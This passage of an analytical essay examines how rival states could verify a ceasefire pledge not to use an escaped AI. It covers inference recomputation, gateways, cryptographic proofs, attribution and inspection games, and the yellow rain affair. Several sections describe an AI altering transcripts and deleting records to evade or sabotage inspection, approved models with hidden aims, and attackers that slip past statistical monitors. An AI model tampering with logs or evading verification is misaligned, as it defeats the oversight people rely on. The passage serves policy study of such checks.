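The method sets the multipliers so that an honest machine's score isn't expected to grow. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville then implies that the chance of such a machine's score ever reaching 200 is at most 0.5%, however long the checks continue. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the possibility that they have underestimated the honest mismatch rate, for a total of 1%.

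In tests on four models, the method caught every simulated attacker that didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Attackers that knew the seed and altered only near-ties often went undetected for all 250 answers. The guarantee also assumes that the machine keeps handling the same kinds of request as during calibration. An accusation would be most dangerous if the ceasefire were starting to collapse, but Blue's officers will ask different questions then, which would make the false alarm rate least certain.

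### Removing the disagreement

The facility could avoid most of these statistics if it reproduced Blue's calculations exactly. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that Nvidia chips gave identical results when the chip type, software, number format, division of work between chips and number of requests processed together were the same. The exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

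Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, so the facility might not need copies of Blue's hardware. Any difference would then count as a failure. Exact checking could also expose a hidden request that Blue had processed alongside the declared ones, because the extra request often changes the rounding of the others, although some neighbouring group sizes gave identical results. The program has reproduced a full calculation for a model with 4 billion parameters, but Blue's headquarters would probably use a far larger one.

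Software that makes every chip add numbers in the same order would help too. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that a model's linear layers, which account for most of its arithmetic, gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips.

A cryptographic proof could let Red check a calculation without repeating it or having the model. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on a Tsinghua University website, Dong says that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened while revealing nothing about a model's parameters or data. Producing such a proof still takes far too long for a headquarters. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a proof for a model with 70 billion parameters that an ordinary processor checked in 46 seconds, but running the model in the required form and preparing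 the proof took about 13.9 hours. To save time, the proof covered only 5 of the 163 pieces of the calculation. If Blue had falsified a single piece, a random choice of five would have included it about 3% of the time.

### What Red may learn from a pass

The facility reports only "pass" or "fail", but even these answers could reveal secrets if Red designed the test. Red could check whether any question mentioned a particular bridge, then repeat the test for other bridges until it worked out Blue's route. To keep Red from aiming the inspection at the records it most wanted, the two sides would have to agree on the test in advance and pick the sample with the same kind of joint random number that the gateway uses.

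A pass means that the declared model produced the recorded answers to the recorded questions, which can contain any text. A Blue officer could copy a plan from the escaped AI into an approved chatbot and ask it to correct the spelling. The exchange would pass because the approved model did write the corrected version. A facility that could read the questions might look for ready-made plans, but finding one wouldn't show that the escaped AI wrote it, because officers also have good reasons to give a chatbot plans they wrote themselves.

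A pass also can't show that an approved model is trustworthy. If the model has hidden aims, recomputation will faithfully reproduce its bad advice.

### What is ready and what needs years

Researchers broadly agree that the rivals couldn't carry out this whole inspection today. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six layers of verification that could each eventually provide their own evidence of compliance.

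| Layer | What it could provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip ran | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Sensors such as power meters | A check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems, and probably a need for separate trusted machines |
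| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries find it hard to check |

Baker and colleagues think the three layers that rely on people are the closest to ready because they need little new technology, but the researchers don't know how well these layers would work. States could probably get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects and tests in which experts try to defeat the equipment. Their paper covers operations that use thousands of chips for several months, so Blue's declared data centre is near the bottom of its range.

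Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort, even though they assume that armies and intelligence services will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover that work. Their forecast depends on governments paying for the equipment and installing it before they need it, which Red and Blue can't do between the ceasefire and the next offensive.

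They are much more doubtful about AI in weapons and other mobile devices used for sensitive purposes. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of work. A drone carries its own chip, has no fixed cable for a gateway to monitor, and may never return with its records. Inspectors who examined one closely could also learn how to jam it. Mittelsteadt's proposed inspection zones would reduce this risk but not remove it. The two governments might do better to apply these inspections to data centres and not to drones.

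The most recent of these assessments is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers. The Safe AI Forum published it five days after the Shenzhen meeting. They describe three potentially complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and note that the available mechanisms vary in maturity. They call for more research and testing, and for work on verification that both countries can trust. Joint development matters because Red would have little reason to trust a gateway that Blue had designed alone, however well it performed in Blue's tests.

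### Keeping records beyond the AI's reach

All of these technical checks rely on records, and an AI that can edit those records can hide what it did. The AI may also have reasons to interfere that neither government shares. Investigators of the July 2026 incident found altered passages in about 7% of the transcripts they examined.

If Blue's data centre wrote its own log, an AI running there could falsify an entry before anyone calculated its hash. The gateway therefore has to be separate from the machines it monitors, and the AI must have no way to change the gateway's software. The gateway should send each hash to Red and the neutral embassy as soon as it is calculated, so that they can detect any later change to Blue's copy of a conversation.

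An AI could also use the inspection against Blue by deleting a few hundred ordinary conversations. Blue could not then produce the text behind their hashes, so it would fail even though its officers had used only approved models. Blue can protect itself by keeping a second copy on storage that is not connected to the AI and where nobody can change or erase records. Red and Blue would also need to prevent any AI that helped with the inspection from editing the evidence or issuing the result by itself.

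### The undeclared server

This kind of inspection covers only the machines Blue declares. Cankaya and colleagues leave hidden computers outside the scope of their gateway, and an inspector who recomputes a sample from one data centre learns nothing about a server elsewhere. Blue could honestly declare the 2,000 chips and pass every inspection for a year while fifty of its officers took advice from an AI running on eight undeclared chips in a basement.

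## Weighing the evidence and deciding whether to accuse

Red will probably have to rely on a few weaker signs of AI use, since it is unlikely ever to find a hidden server. These signs might include artillery strikes that come very soon after a depot moves, an intruder who recovers from errors within seconds, or a defector who says that "the machine" chose the date of the offensive. Each has an innocent explanation, so Red's ministers have to decide how much the signs prove together and whether that is enough to accuse Blue.

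### Adding up weak signs

Suppose Red's analysts start with a 20% chance that Blue is cheating. They look for quick strikes on the depots, which they expect 60% of the time if Blue is cheating and 10% of the time if it is honest. In 100 such cases, Blue would be cheating in 20 and make quick strikes in 12 of those. It would be honest in the other 80 and make quick strikes in 8. Blue is therefore cheating in 12 of the 20 cases with quick strikes, so seeing them raises Red's estimate to 60%. Blue is also cheating in 8 of the 80 cases without quick strikes, so not seeing them lowers the estimate to 10%.

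Now suppose the pledge allows approved AI, and honest armies use it so widely that 40% of them strike this quickly. The sign then appears in 32 of the 80 honest cases. Seeing it raises Red's estimate only to 27% (12 cases in 44), and not seeing it lowers the estimate only to 14%. Cheats show the sign as often as before, but it is much weaker evidence of cheating because honest armies often show it too.

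The strength of a sign depends on how many times more likely it is if Blue is cheating than if Blue is not. This ratio is 6 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Analysts can multiply the odds of cheating by this ratio. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and a ratio of 6 makes them 6 to 4, or 60%. Another independent sign of the same strength would make them 36 to 4, or 90%. Three independent signs with a ratio of 1.5 would raise the original 20% to only 46%.

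Signs with a common cause should not be treated as independent. Suppose Blue's aircraft also start hitting the depots quickly. If the gunners and the pilots use the same list of depots, the air strikes would follow whether the list came from the AI or from a spy, so they add no evidence, and Red should leave the estimate at 60% rather than multiply by 6 again. Often the overlap is only partial. If, after the quick artillery strikes, Red would expect quick air strikes 80% of the time from a cheating Blue and 50% of the time from an honest one, the ratio is 1.6 and the estimate rises to 71%.

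Red also has to count the signs it looked for and didn't find. If its analysts check for ten independent signs, and an honest Blue shows each of them 10% of the time, they have a 65% chance of finding at least one even if Blue is honest.

People who agree about all this can still disagree about whether Blue is covertly using untrusted AI. A Red general who started at 50% would be 86% sure after seeing the quick strikes, while a neutral diplomat who started at 5% would be only 24% sure. Red may need much more evidence to persuade the embassy than to persuade itself.

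### How sure is sure enough?

Let F be the harm Red would do by accusing an honest Blue, and M the harm it would suffer by failing to accuse a cheating one. If p is the chance that Blue is cheating, Red should accuse when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

p > F/(F + M).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and an estimate of 60% is enough. If a false accusation is twice as harmful, the threshold is 67%, and Red should wait.

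A false accusation could destroy a pledge that Blue was keeping, and Blue might then accept the AI's help because it was being punished for it anyway. If Red misses a breach, Blue keeps its advantage and the AI keeps its foothold. Both harms depend on what Red does next, so Red needs a different threshold for each response. Jonathan Tucker (2001), in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, suggests a similar approach for arms control treaties. A government that wants to voice concern or justify an inspection may need to show only that a breach is more likely than not, as in a civil court. One that wants other countries to impose sanctions should come close to the standard of a criminal trial.

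Intelligence agencies usually express probabilities to ministers in words instead of numbers. Since 2015, a directive for US agencies has defined "likely" as 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. Analysts also state whether their confidence is low, moderate or high, based on the quality of their sources and reasoning. The directive bars them from putting both in one sentence, because readers confuse them. Red's analysts would have to say that Blue is "likely" to be cheating and state separately that they have low confidence in this judgement, because nobody has measured how often honest armies strike this quickly. If the rate were 20% instead of the assumed 10%, their estimate that Blue is cheating would fall from 60% to 43%. Tucker warns that policymakers tend to disregard such caveats.

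### Yellow rain

The United States had to decide whether to accuse a rival during the Cold War. On 13 September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying trichothecenes, which are poisons made by moulds, to its allies in Laos and Vietnam for use against rebels. He said Soviet forces were also using them in Afghanistan. If he was right, the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention.

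Refugees, most of them Hmong from Laos, had described hundreds of attacks and thousands of deaths. Many spoke of a yellow liquid that fell from aircraft and sounded like rain. They handed over leaves with yellow spots, and American university laboratories reported finding the toxins in them. Defectors described Soviet advisers handling chemical weapons, and the government said it also had secret intelligence. A 1982 intelligence estimate conceded that the evidence of a Soviet role was not "proof in the scientific sense" but called the case "thoroughly convincing".

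According to Tucker, no piece of this evidence was strong enough alone, but together the pieces seemed to form a coherent picture. That reasoning is sound if the pieces are independent, but many of these weren't. Nearly all the Hmong accounts came from two refugee camps run by former officers of the army that had fought the Laotian government. Hmong military leaders were allowed to choose whom the Americans interviewed, and they left out people who hadn't seen an attack. Hundreds of accounts may therefore have been little stronger as evidence than a few.

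The laboratory results had a similar weakness. Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, point out that nearly all the toxin findings behind the charge came from one laboratory, at the University of Minnesota. That laboratory had worked with large amounts of the same toxins and could have contaminated the samples. The US Army's own laboratory tested 251 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes, and British, French and Swedish defence laboratories found none either.

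In January 1982 a British government scientist examined a yellow spot under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the weapon's makers had added pollen to carry the toxin into people's lungs. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, and his colleagues offered the simpler explanation that the spots were honeybee droppings. The pollen came from local plants, the mixture differed even between spots on one leaf, and the grains were hollow, as if bees had digested them. In Thailand in 1984, Meselson and two bee experts saw a swarm, flying too high to see easily, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre in a few minutes. Chinese villagers had mistaken such a shower for poison in 1976. Meselson attributed the refugees' illnesses to natural disease, battle injuries and perhaps mouldy food.

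Later work by the US government itself supported the doubters. From late 1983 a joint team from the State and Defense departments questioned refugees again, and some withdrew or changed their stories. The team investigated 36 suspected attacks in about seven months and found no medical evidence to confirm any of them. According to a 1987 US military intelligence report, the Minnesota laboratory had tested 146 controls, people who were not thought to have been attacked, and found toxins in 24 of them (16%).

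The laboratory had earlier reported toxins in nearly 40% of about 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims. Taken at face value, a positive result was therefore about 2.4 times as common among alleged victims as among controls, which is far weaker evidence than the government had implied by saying that controls were always negative. Even this ratio probably overstates the strength of the evidence, because the government had not checked that the two groups ate the same food, and refugees usually gave samples weeks after the alleged attack. In US Army experiments on monkeys, blood tests could reveal the poisoning for only about six hours. Investigators also never recovered a contaminated shell or rocket, though they should have found some if there had been hundreds of attacks.

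Defenders of the charge still asked why bees that had lived in the region for centuries should cause alarm only where Soviet-backed forces were fighting rebels. This is a fair question, but the refugees whom the Americans were asking about poison came from those same places. The defenders also argued that the toxins had decayed before other laboratories tested for them. A US Navy researcher did find that trichothecenes disappear from the surface of leaves within a week. But the sample with the highest reported level reached Minnesota seven months after the alleged attack, and neither the American nor the British government laboratory could later find the toxins in its portion of that sample.

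The United States has never withdrawn the accusation, according to Meselson and Robinson. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) describes how the Reagan administration repeated it in reports to Congress between 1984 and 1987. Robert Gates admitted in 1991, while seeking confirmation as head of the CIA, that the claim about Afghanistan was false. In 2001, Tucker still considered it a mystery whether Laotian and Vietnamese forces had used some toxin or other chemical. Meselson and Robinson concluded in 2008 that those forces had used nothing beyond riot-control agents such as tear gas. Meselson was a party to the dispute, but the evidence that the yellow spots came from bees is very strong, and the evidence of toxin attacks is poor. Some other chemical is harder to rule out, because Laos and Vietnam never let UN investigators visit the sites.

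The affair also made later accusations less credible. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, says the affair led many American allies to conclude that Washington could not be trusted to keep the evidence straight. If Red accuses Blue on evidence like this, neutral governments may not believe Red when it later has a good case.

### When silence pays

Even if Red is sure that Blue has cheated, it may do better to keep quiet. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, analyse this choice as a game between an attacker and its victim. They call an attacker vulnerable if blame would hurt it, perhaps because the victim can strike back or because publicity would damage the attacker's position. Blaming a vulnerable attacker gains the victim g. Blaming one that isn't vulnerable costs the victim C,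 for instance by making it look weak. Silence costs n, mainly in public anger. If v is the chance that the attacker is vulnerable, a victim that can't tell which kind it faces should assign blame when

v > (C − n)/(g + C).

If g is 4, C is 6 and n is 1, the victim should speak up when v is above 50%. If the public finds out about the attack and n rises to 4, the threshold drops to 20%.

The game assumes that the attack happened, so Red has to judge both v and, separately, the chance that Blue broke the pledge. An accusation would hurt Blue badly if Blue's allies feared the escaped AI and might stop sending weapons, but it would achieve much less if Blue had no allies to lose.

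A victim that knows its attacker isn't vulnerable should assign blame only if staying silent would hurt it more. Edwards and colleagues use this to explain why Syria did not at first even acknowledge that Israel had destroyed a nuclear facility Syria was building. Syria had no good way to retaliate, and accusing Israel without responding would have made it look weak. By contrast, public pressure in 2016 led the United States to blame Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, even though President Obama doubted that shaming would work.

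An accusation can also reveal how the victim found out, and Edwards and colleagues list the exposure of technical abilities among its possible costs. Blue would change its ciphers if Red published an intercepted message, and would look for the informant if Red described the basement. But keeping the evidence secret makes an accusation less convincing. When the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, outside experts were sceptical until more evidence emerged. During the yellow rain dispute, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute said it would be wrong to pay attention to claims about secret proof.

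Red can reduce this problem by finding other evidence that it can publish without exposing its source. If an informant reveals where Blue is building a server farm for the AI, Red can photograph the site and publish only the photograph, much as Britain used reconnaissance flights as a cover story for Ultra intelligence. Red could also show the secret evidence to the neutral embassy, if it trusts the embassy's staff to protect the source.

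### When there is more than one suspect

Now suppose a third state, Green, has joined the pledge, and Red discovers that somebody has used the escaped AI to attack its networks. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies how well a victim can deter several possible attackers when it can't be sure who is responsible. If Blue becomes more aggressive, Red will suspect Blue more and Green less after any attack. Green then runs less risk of punishment, so it attacks more often too. According to American officials, Russian military hackers also hid behind another suspect when they attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses.

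Better detection can therefore make matters worse. In an example adapted from Baliga and colleagues, with Red, Blue and Green in place of Iran, Israel and Saudi Arabia, Red punishes a suspect only if it is more than 75% sure that the suspect is guilty. Red misses a third of Blue's attacks and traces the rest to Blue. It also misses a third of Green's attacks and traces another third to Green, but the evidence from the remaining third points to Blue. Blue attacks on 80% of its opportunities and Green on 50%. Red can therefore be 76% sure that Blue is guilty when the evidence points to Blue, and certain that Green is guilty when it points to Green, so it punishes in both cases.

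Red then improves its sensors and detects every attack by Blue, but the newly detected ones look like Green's. When the evidence points to Green, the chance that Green is guilty is now only 38%, so Red stops punishing anyone in those cases. Green, now safe, attacks at every opportunity. Some of Green's attacks look like Blue's, so Red can no longer be 75% sure of Blue's guilt either. It stops punishing Blue, and Blue also attacks at every opportunity.

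More certainty can also backfire, even with a single suspect. Suppose Red punishes Blue whenever an attack seems to come from Blue's servers, and then learns of code that only Blue uses. Finding the code proves Blue's guilt, but when Red doesn't find it, Red becomes less sure than before and punishes less often. In a numerical example from Baliga and colleagues, this raises the attack rate from 25% to 33%.

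| Change in Red's evidence | Effect on deterrence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Helps | Each alarm is better evidence of an attack |
| More attacks detected and traced to the right suspect | Helps | The guilty face more punishment, and nobody else looks guiltier |
| Some attacks missed that Red used to blame on the wrong suspect | Helps | Evidence against each suspect becomes more reliable |
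| More attacks detected, with no change in how well Red tells suspects apart | Helps | False alarms become a smaller share of all alarms |
| More attacks detected that look like somebody else's | Can weaken it | Red is less sure whom to punish |
| Proof found in some cases that Red would have punished anyway | Can weaken it | Cases without proof look more innocent |

These results assume that the suspects know roughly how good Red's detection is and that they fear punishment. Blue and Green probably fear it, but the escaped AI might not, and it could attack without orders from either.

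Baliga and colleagues also find that a victim deters attacks better if it can commit in advance to a response. But it shouldn't promise to punish more severely after every sign, because some are too ambiguous. Red might commit to suspending the pledge if it finds the escaped AI's files on a Blue army computer, but only to asking questions if it sees quick strikes.

### After detection, what?

Catching one cheat doesn't deter the next unless there are consequences. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Ikle (1960) argues that the risk of detection won't deter a violator who expects to gain more from cheating than it will lose from the consequences. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made the point better known in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?"

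Roberts summarises Iklé's answers, most of which were pessimistic. International outrage over a violation fades quickly. Governments may avoid economic sanctions that would disrupt policies they care about more. An injured state can restore the military balance to what it would have been without the treaty, but a state that expects nothing worse has little to lose by cheating. Iklé thought punishment that went beyond restoring the balance would deter better, though the injured state would have to accept higher military spending and a more intense arms race.

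Restoration is especially unattractive under this pledge. If Blue has accepted the AI's help, the direct way for Red to restore the balance is to accept it too, which the pledge was meant to prevent. Red would do better to make up the difference with approved AI, more weapons or help from allies.

Red has at least five possible responses. The percentages below come from applying the earlier threshold formula to illustrative guesses about how much harm each response would do if Blue were honest, compared with how much good it would do if Blue were cheating.

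| Response | Main risk | Harm if honest, relative to benefit if cheating | How sure Red should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | Blue hides the evidence | One-ninth | 10% |
| Demand for access | Blue refuses for honest reasons | Half | 33% |
| Publication | Red exposes a source or loses credibility | 3 times | 75% |
| Suspension of the pledge | Both sides turn to the AI | 4 times | 80% |
| Retaliation | The war escalates | 9 times | 90% |

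If Red thinks there is a 60% chance that Blue is cheating, it should photograph any suspected site and then ask Blue for an explanation and for access, but it shouldn't publish yet. Suppose a cheating Blue would refuse access 90% of the time and an honest Blue 60%, since either would have military secrets to protect. A refusal then raises Red's estimate to 69%, which is still too low to publish. If Blue instead opens its declared data centre and passes the inspection, Red's estimate should fall only slightly, because a cheat with a hidden server would usually pass too. If an honest Blue would pass 95% of the time and a cheating one 80%, the estimate falls to 56%.

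In either case, Red's best course is to look for another independent sign. A sign as strong as the quick strikes would raise the probability from 69% to 93%, which on these figures is enough for any of the five responses.

Following the steps in order doesn't make up for bad evidence. The United States protested privately about yellow rain to Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union in 1979, and all three denied the charge. It published its case in 1980 and persuaded the UN to investigate, but the investigation was inconclusive. Before Haig's speech, the United States never tested the refugees' accounts as carefully as its own team did after 1983.

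Mild responses can also weaken deterrence. Baliga and colleagues show that giving a victim a weaker weapon can have this effect, because a victim who is unsure will be tempted to use it instead of a stronger one. If Blue expects nothing worse than polite questions, it has less reason to keep its word. Red could set a deadline with its query, such as 14 days, after which it would take its evidence to the embassy.

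Publication and suspension work best if other governments join in. Roberts observes that states show little interest in enforcing a treaty when the breach doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern governments, for example, did little about North Korea's nuclear programme. An escaped AI with its own server farm might worry neutral states more than a distant country's nuclear weapons, if they believe Red's evidence.

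Retaliation leaves the least room to correct a mistake. In 1998 American investigators at first blamed Iraq for a series of intrusions into military computers, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. That August, American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that Washington said had made an ingredient of nerve gas. The physical evidence it disclosed was one soil sample, which no laboratory in a neutral country had confirmed.

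## How weak verification changes the incentive to keep the pledge

Before accepting the AI's help, Blue's ministers will ask how likely Red is to find out in time and how Red would respond, and Red's ministers will ask the same about Blue. Both governments know roughly how good the checks are. If the checks are weak, either government can be tempted to break the pledge because it might not be caught, or can break it out of fear that the other is secretly doing so, even before anyone has found a suspicious document.

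### When cheating pays

Let G be what Blue gains by cheating if Red doesn't find out in time, L what Blue loses if Red does, and d the detection probability. If keeping the pledge counts as 0, cheating is worth on average

(1 − d)G − dL.

This is negative, so cheating doesn't pay, when

d > G/(G + L).

| What Blue expects | G | L | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest advantage and a mild penalty | 10 | 5 | 67% |
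| A decisive advantage and a mild penalty | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| A modest advantage and a severe penalty | 10 | 50 | 17% |

The units are arbitrary, since only the ratio of G to L matters. If Blue thinks the AI will win the war for it, Red needs a 95% chance of catching Blue in time, which Red can't achieve when the AI runs on one server in a basement. A severe penalty makes a much lower chance sufficient, but only if Blue believes Red would impose it. If Blue expects Red only to restore the military balance, as Iklé feared, L is close to 0 and Red needs a detection probability close to 100%.

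False alarms weaken deterrence too. If Red punishes an honest Blue with probability f, keeping the pledge is worth −fL instead of 0, and the condition becomes

(d − f)L > (1 − d)G.

With G at 10, L at 20 and d at 50%, Blue has a reason to keep the pledge only while f is below 25%. Above that, Blue would be penalized so often while keeping the pledge that it would do better to use the AI.

### How fear can break the pledge

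Red also has to consider whether Blue is already cheating, which it estimates has probability p. Suppose Red loses S = 30 if it keeps the pledge while Blue cheats, and M = 15 if both cheat. G stays at 10, L at 20 and d at 50%.

If Red keeps the pledge, it loses 30p on average, where p is the probability that Blue cheats. If Red cheats against an honest Blue, it gains 10 half the time and loses 20 half the time, for an average loss of 5. Against a cheating Blue it loses 15. Its average loss from cheating is 5(1 − p) + 15p, or 5 + 10p. Keeping the pledge is better for Red when 30p is less than 5 + 10p, which is when p is below 25%.

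These checks would deter Red if it trusted Blue, since the 50% detection probability is well above the 33% that the first formula requires. They stop deterring Red once it sees more than one chance in four that Blue is cheating. In general, if c is the average loss from cheating on an honest rival, Red should keep the pledge while

p < c/(c + S − M).

Weak verification worsens both sides of this inequality. It lowers c because Red is less likely to get caught, and it leaves Red without evidence that could lower p. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) similarly argues that restraint is rational for the two powers only if each is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

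A government that dislikes the idea of using the AI may still end up using it if it suspects that its rival has. Suppose nobody can check for cheating, and Red's ministers believe they will eventually lose 12 by accepting the AI's help, whatever Blue does. Cheating while Blue is honest would also gain them 10, leaving them 2 worse off, so they would keep the pledge if they trusted Blue. But if Blue is cheating, they lose 30 by keeping the pledge and only 27 by breaking it. They should therefore accept the AI's help once they think the chance that Blue has accepted it is above 40%. Quick artillery strikes on Red's depots could raise their estimate from 20% to 60%, so a single ambiguous sign might be enough to make them break the pledge.

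Blue's ministers can follow the same reasoning. If they suspect that Red's estimate has passed 40%, they should expect Red to cheat and raise their own estimate too. Both governments could then accept the AI's help, even though each would have refused if it could have seen inside the other's headquarters. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligent AI, explains why verification can prevent this without changing anyone's payoffs. Each side would still defect if the other did, but neither has a reason to defect first when the other would see it and follow.

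Doubt about a rival's pledge may have contributed to the Soviet biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, one of its senior managers, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the United States when it announced in 1969 that it was giving up such weapons. He had an interest in presenting the programme as defensive, and the Soviet Union had other motives, so disbelief was probably only part of the explanation.

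### Why random inspections leave some cheating

Red can't inspect everything, so during a ceasefire it might inspect at random. Mathematicians study this with inspection games, models in which an inspector with limited resources faces somebody who could gain by breaking a rule. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written for the RAND Corporation, is an early example. In its model, the inspector may examine only a fixed number of items, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests.

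Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and Daley describes both figures as political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

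Suppose each inspection costs Red 1, always catches a breach in progress, and is worth 20 to Red when it does. If Blue never cheated, Red would stop inspecting to save money. Blue would then start cheating, Red would inspect every time, and Blue would stop again. In the only stable outcome, or equilibrium, both act unpredictably. Red inspects just often enough that Blue gains nothing on average by cheating, which is 67% of the time if G is 10 and L is 5. Blue cheats just often enough to make an inspection worth its cost, which is 1 time in 20. *A quantum extension to inspection game* (2015) gives the same kind of formula for an employer who may check on a worker. The worker shirks with a probability equal to the cost of checking divided by the wage at stake.

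If the penalty L rises from 5 to 50 in this game, Blue still cheats 5% of the time, because that rate depends only on Red's payoffs. Red's inspection rate falls from 67% to 17%.

Cheating is more common when Blue can count how many inspections Red has left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a general version of Dresher's problem. In a small case, Red has one inspection to use in two months, and Blue wants to cheat once. Blue loses as much if caught as it gains if not, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Blue would wait for the second month if Red always inspected in the first, and would cheat at once if Red always saved its inspection.

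In equilibrium, Red inspects in the first month with probability one-third, and Blue cheats in that month with the same probability. If Blue holds back and sees Red use its inspection, it cheats in the second month without risk. Altogether, Blue cheats 56% of the time and gets away with it in four out of five of those cases.

Red does better if it can commit to a schedule in advance. *Inspection Games*, a survey of the field by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), calls this leadership. If Red commits to inspecting in the first month with a probability slightly above one-third, Blue does better to wait, and cheats in the second month only if Red has already used its inspection. That lowers the chance of cheating from 56% to about 33%. The commitment has to be binding, because once Red knows that Blue will behave in the first month, it will want to save its inspection for the second.

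Red and Blue could bind themselves by jointly drawing a random number each month to decide whether an inspection takes place. This would also avoid a fixed quota, which always leaves a period after the last visit when cheating is safe. But in the games, an inspector who looks at the right time will find the breach, whereas Red's inspectors would be visiting the declared data centre while the server was somewhere else.

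### False alarms between honest governments

Cooperation can break down even if nobody cheats. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied firms that agree to limit their output to keep prices high. The firms can't see each other's output, so they watch the market price. If it falls below an agreed level, they all produce more for a fixed period, which hurts everyone's profits, and then limit their output again. In the model no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows that a low price only reflects weak demand. They still respond to low prices by producing more, because if they didn't, each could profit by secretly exceeding its limit.

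Suppose Red and Blue agree to suspend the pledge for three months whenever either fails a monthly test, and an honest government fails 5% of the time. Even if both are honest, the chance of at least one suspension in the first year is about 71%. The firms can end a price war and resume cooperating, but Red and Blue might not be able to restore the pledge, since an AI that has worked inside a headquarters for three months may be hard to remove. They should choose a reversible automatic response, such as extra inspections or a pause in prisoner exchanges.

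### Proof that arrives too late

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) says an inspector wants to deter violations and, failing that, to detect them as surely and as soon as possible. For Red, speed may matter more than certainty. Suppose Blue starts taking the AI's advice four months before its spring offensive, and Red has an 8% chance of finding proof in any month. Red then has an 86% chance of finding it within two years but only a 28% chance before the offensive. If G is 10 and L is 20, deterring Blue requires a 33% chance of detection before the offensive, so Blue cheats even though it expects Red to find proof eventually.

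Late proof can still help deter cheating. In this example, Blue would no longer gain from cheating if it expected to lose just 3 for a breach that Red proved after the offensive but within the two years. But if the offensive wins the war, Red may have no way to impose even that penalty.

Faster checks leave a cheat less time to act before being caught. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that if AI chips had built-in checks that worked almost in real time, a state that broke an agreement might have only hours to complete a decisive move. Such checks would help with chips that Blue has declared, but not with older chips in a basement.

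The time available can also shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and one that is six months behind. The pause stops research on more capable AI, but both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. A country that secretly resumes research therefore makes faster progress the later it starts. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it resumed at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it resumed after two years.

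The shorter this period, the more monitoring the countries need to deter cheating, and each will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, the cost of monitoring reaches that limit after 18.9 months. Halving the cost postpones this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan presents these figures, which depend on assumed values, as an illustration.

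Red and Blue are in a worse position than Gan's two countries, because Blue can benefit without building anything first. Red may have only weeks to respond between the first piece of advice and the campaign it shapes.

### Is a pledge that nobody can check worth having?

Sceptics argue that a weakly verified pledge can be worse than none because it restrains only the side that keeps its word. Suppose Red will keep its promise because it has independent courts, a free press and officials who take treaties seriously. Blue has none of these. Without a pledge, both would use the AI and each would lose 15. With one, Red loses 30 if Blue cheats and nothing if Blue complies, so the pledge harms Red if the chance that Blue cheats is above 50%. The harm is greater if Red's generals trust Blue's pledge and neglect their defences.

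This argument has supporters in both arms control and AI policy. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) reports that opponents of a slowdown say the United States must race because it couldn't verify that China was slowing down too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) favours arms control but describes a difficulty that supports the sceptics' case. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could measure neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same, but AI offers no comparable physical measurement.

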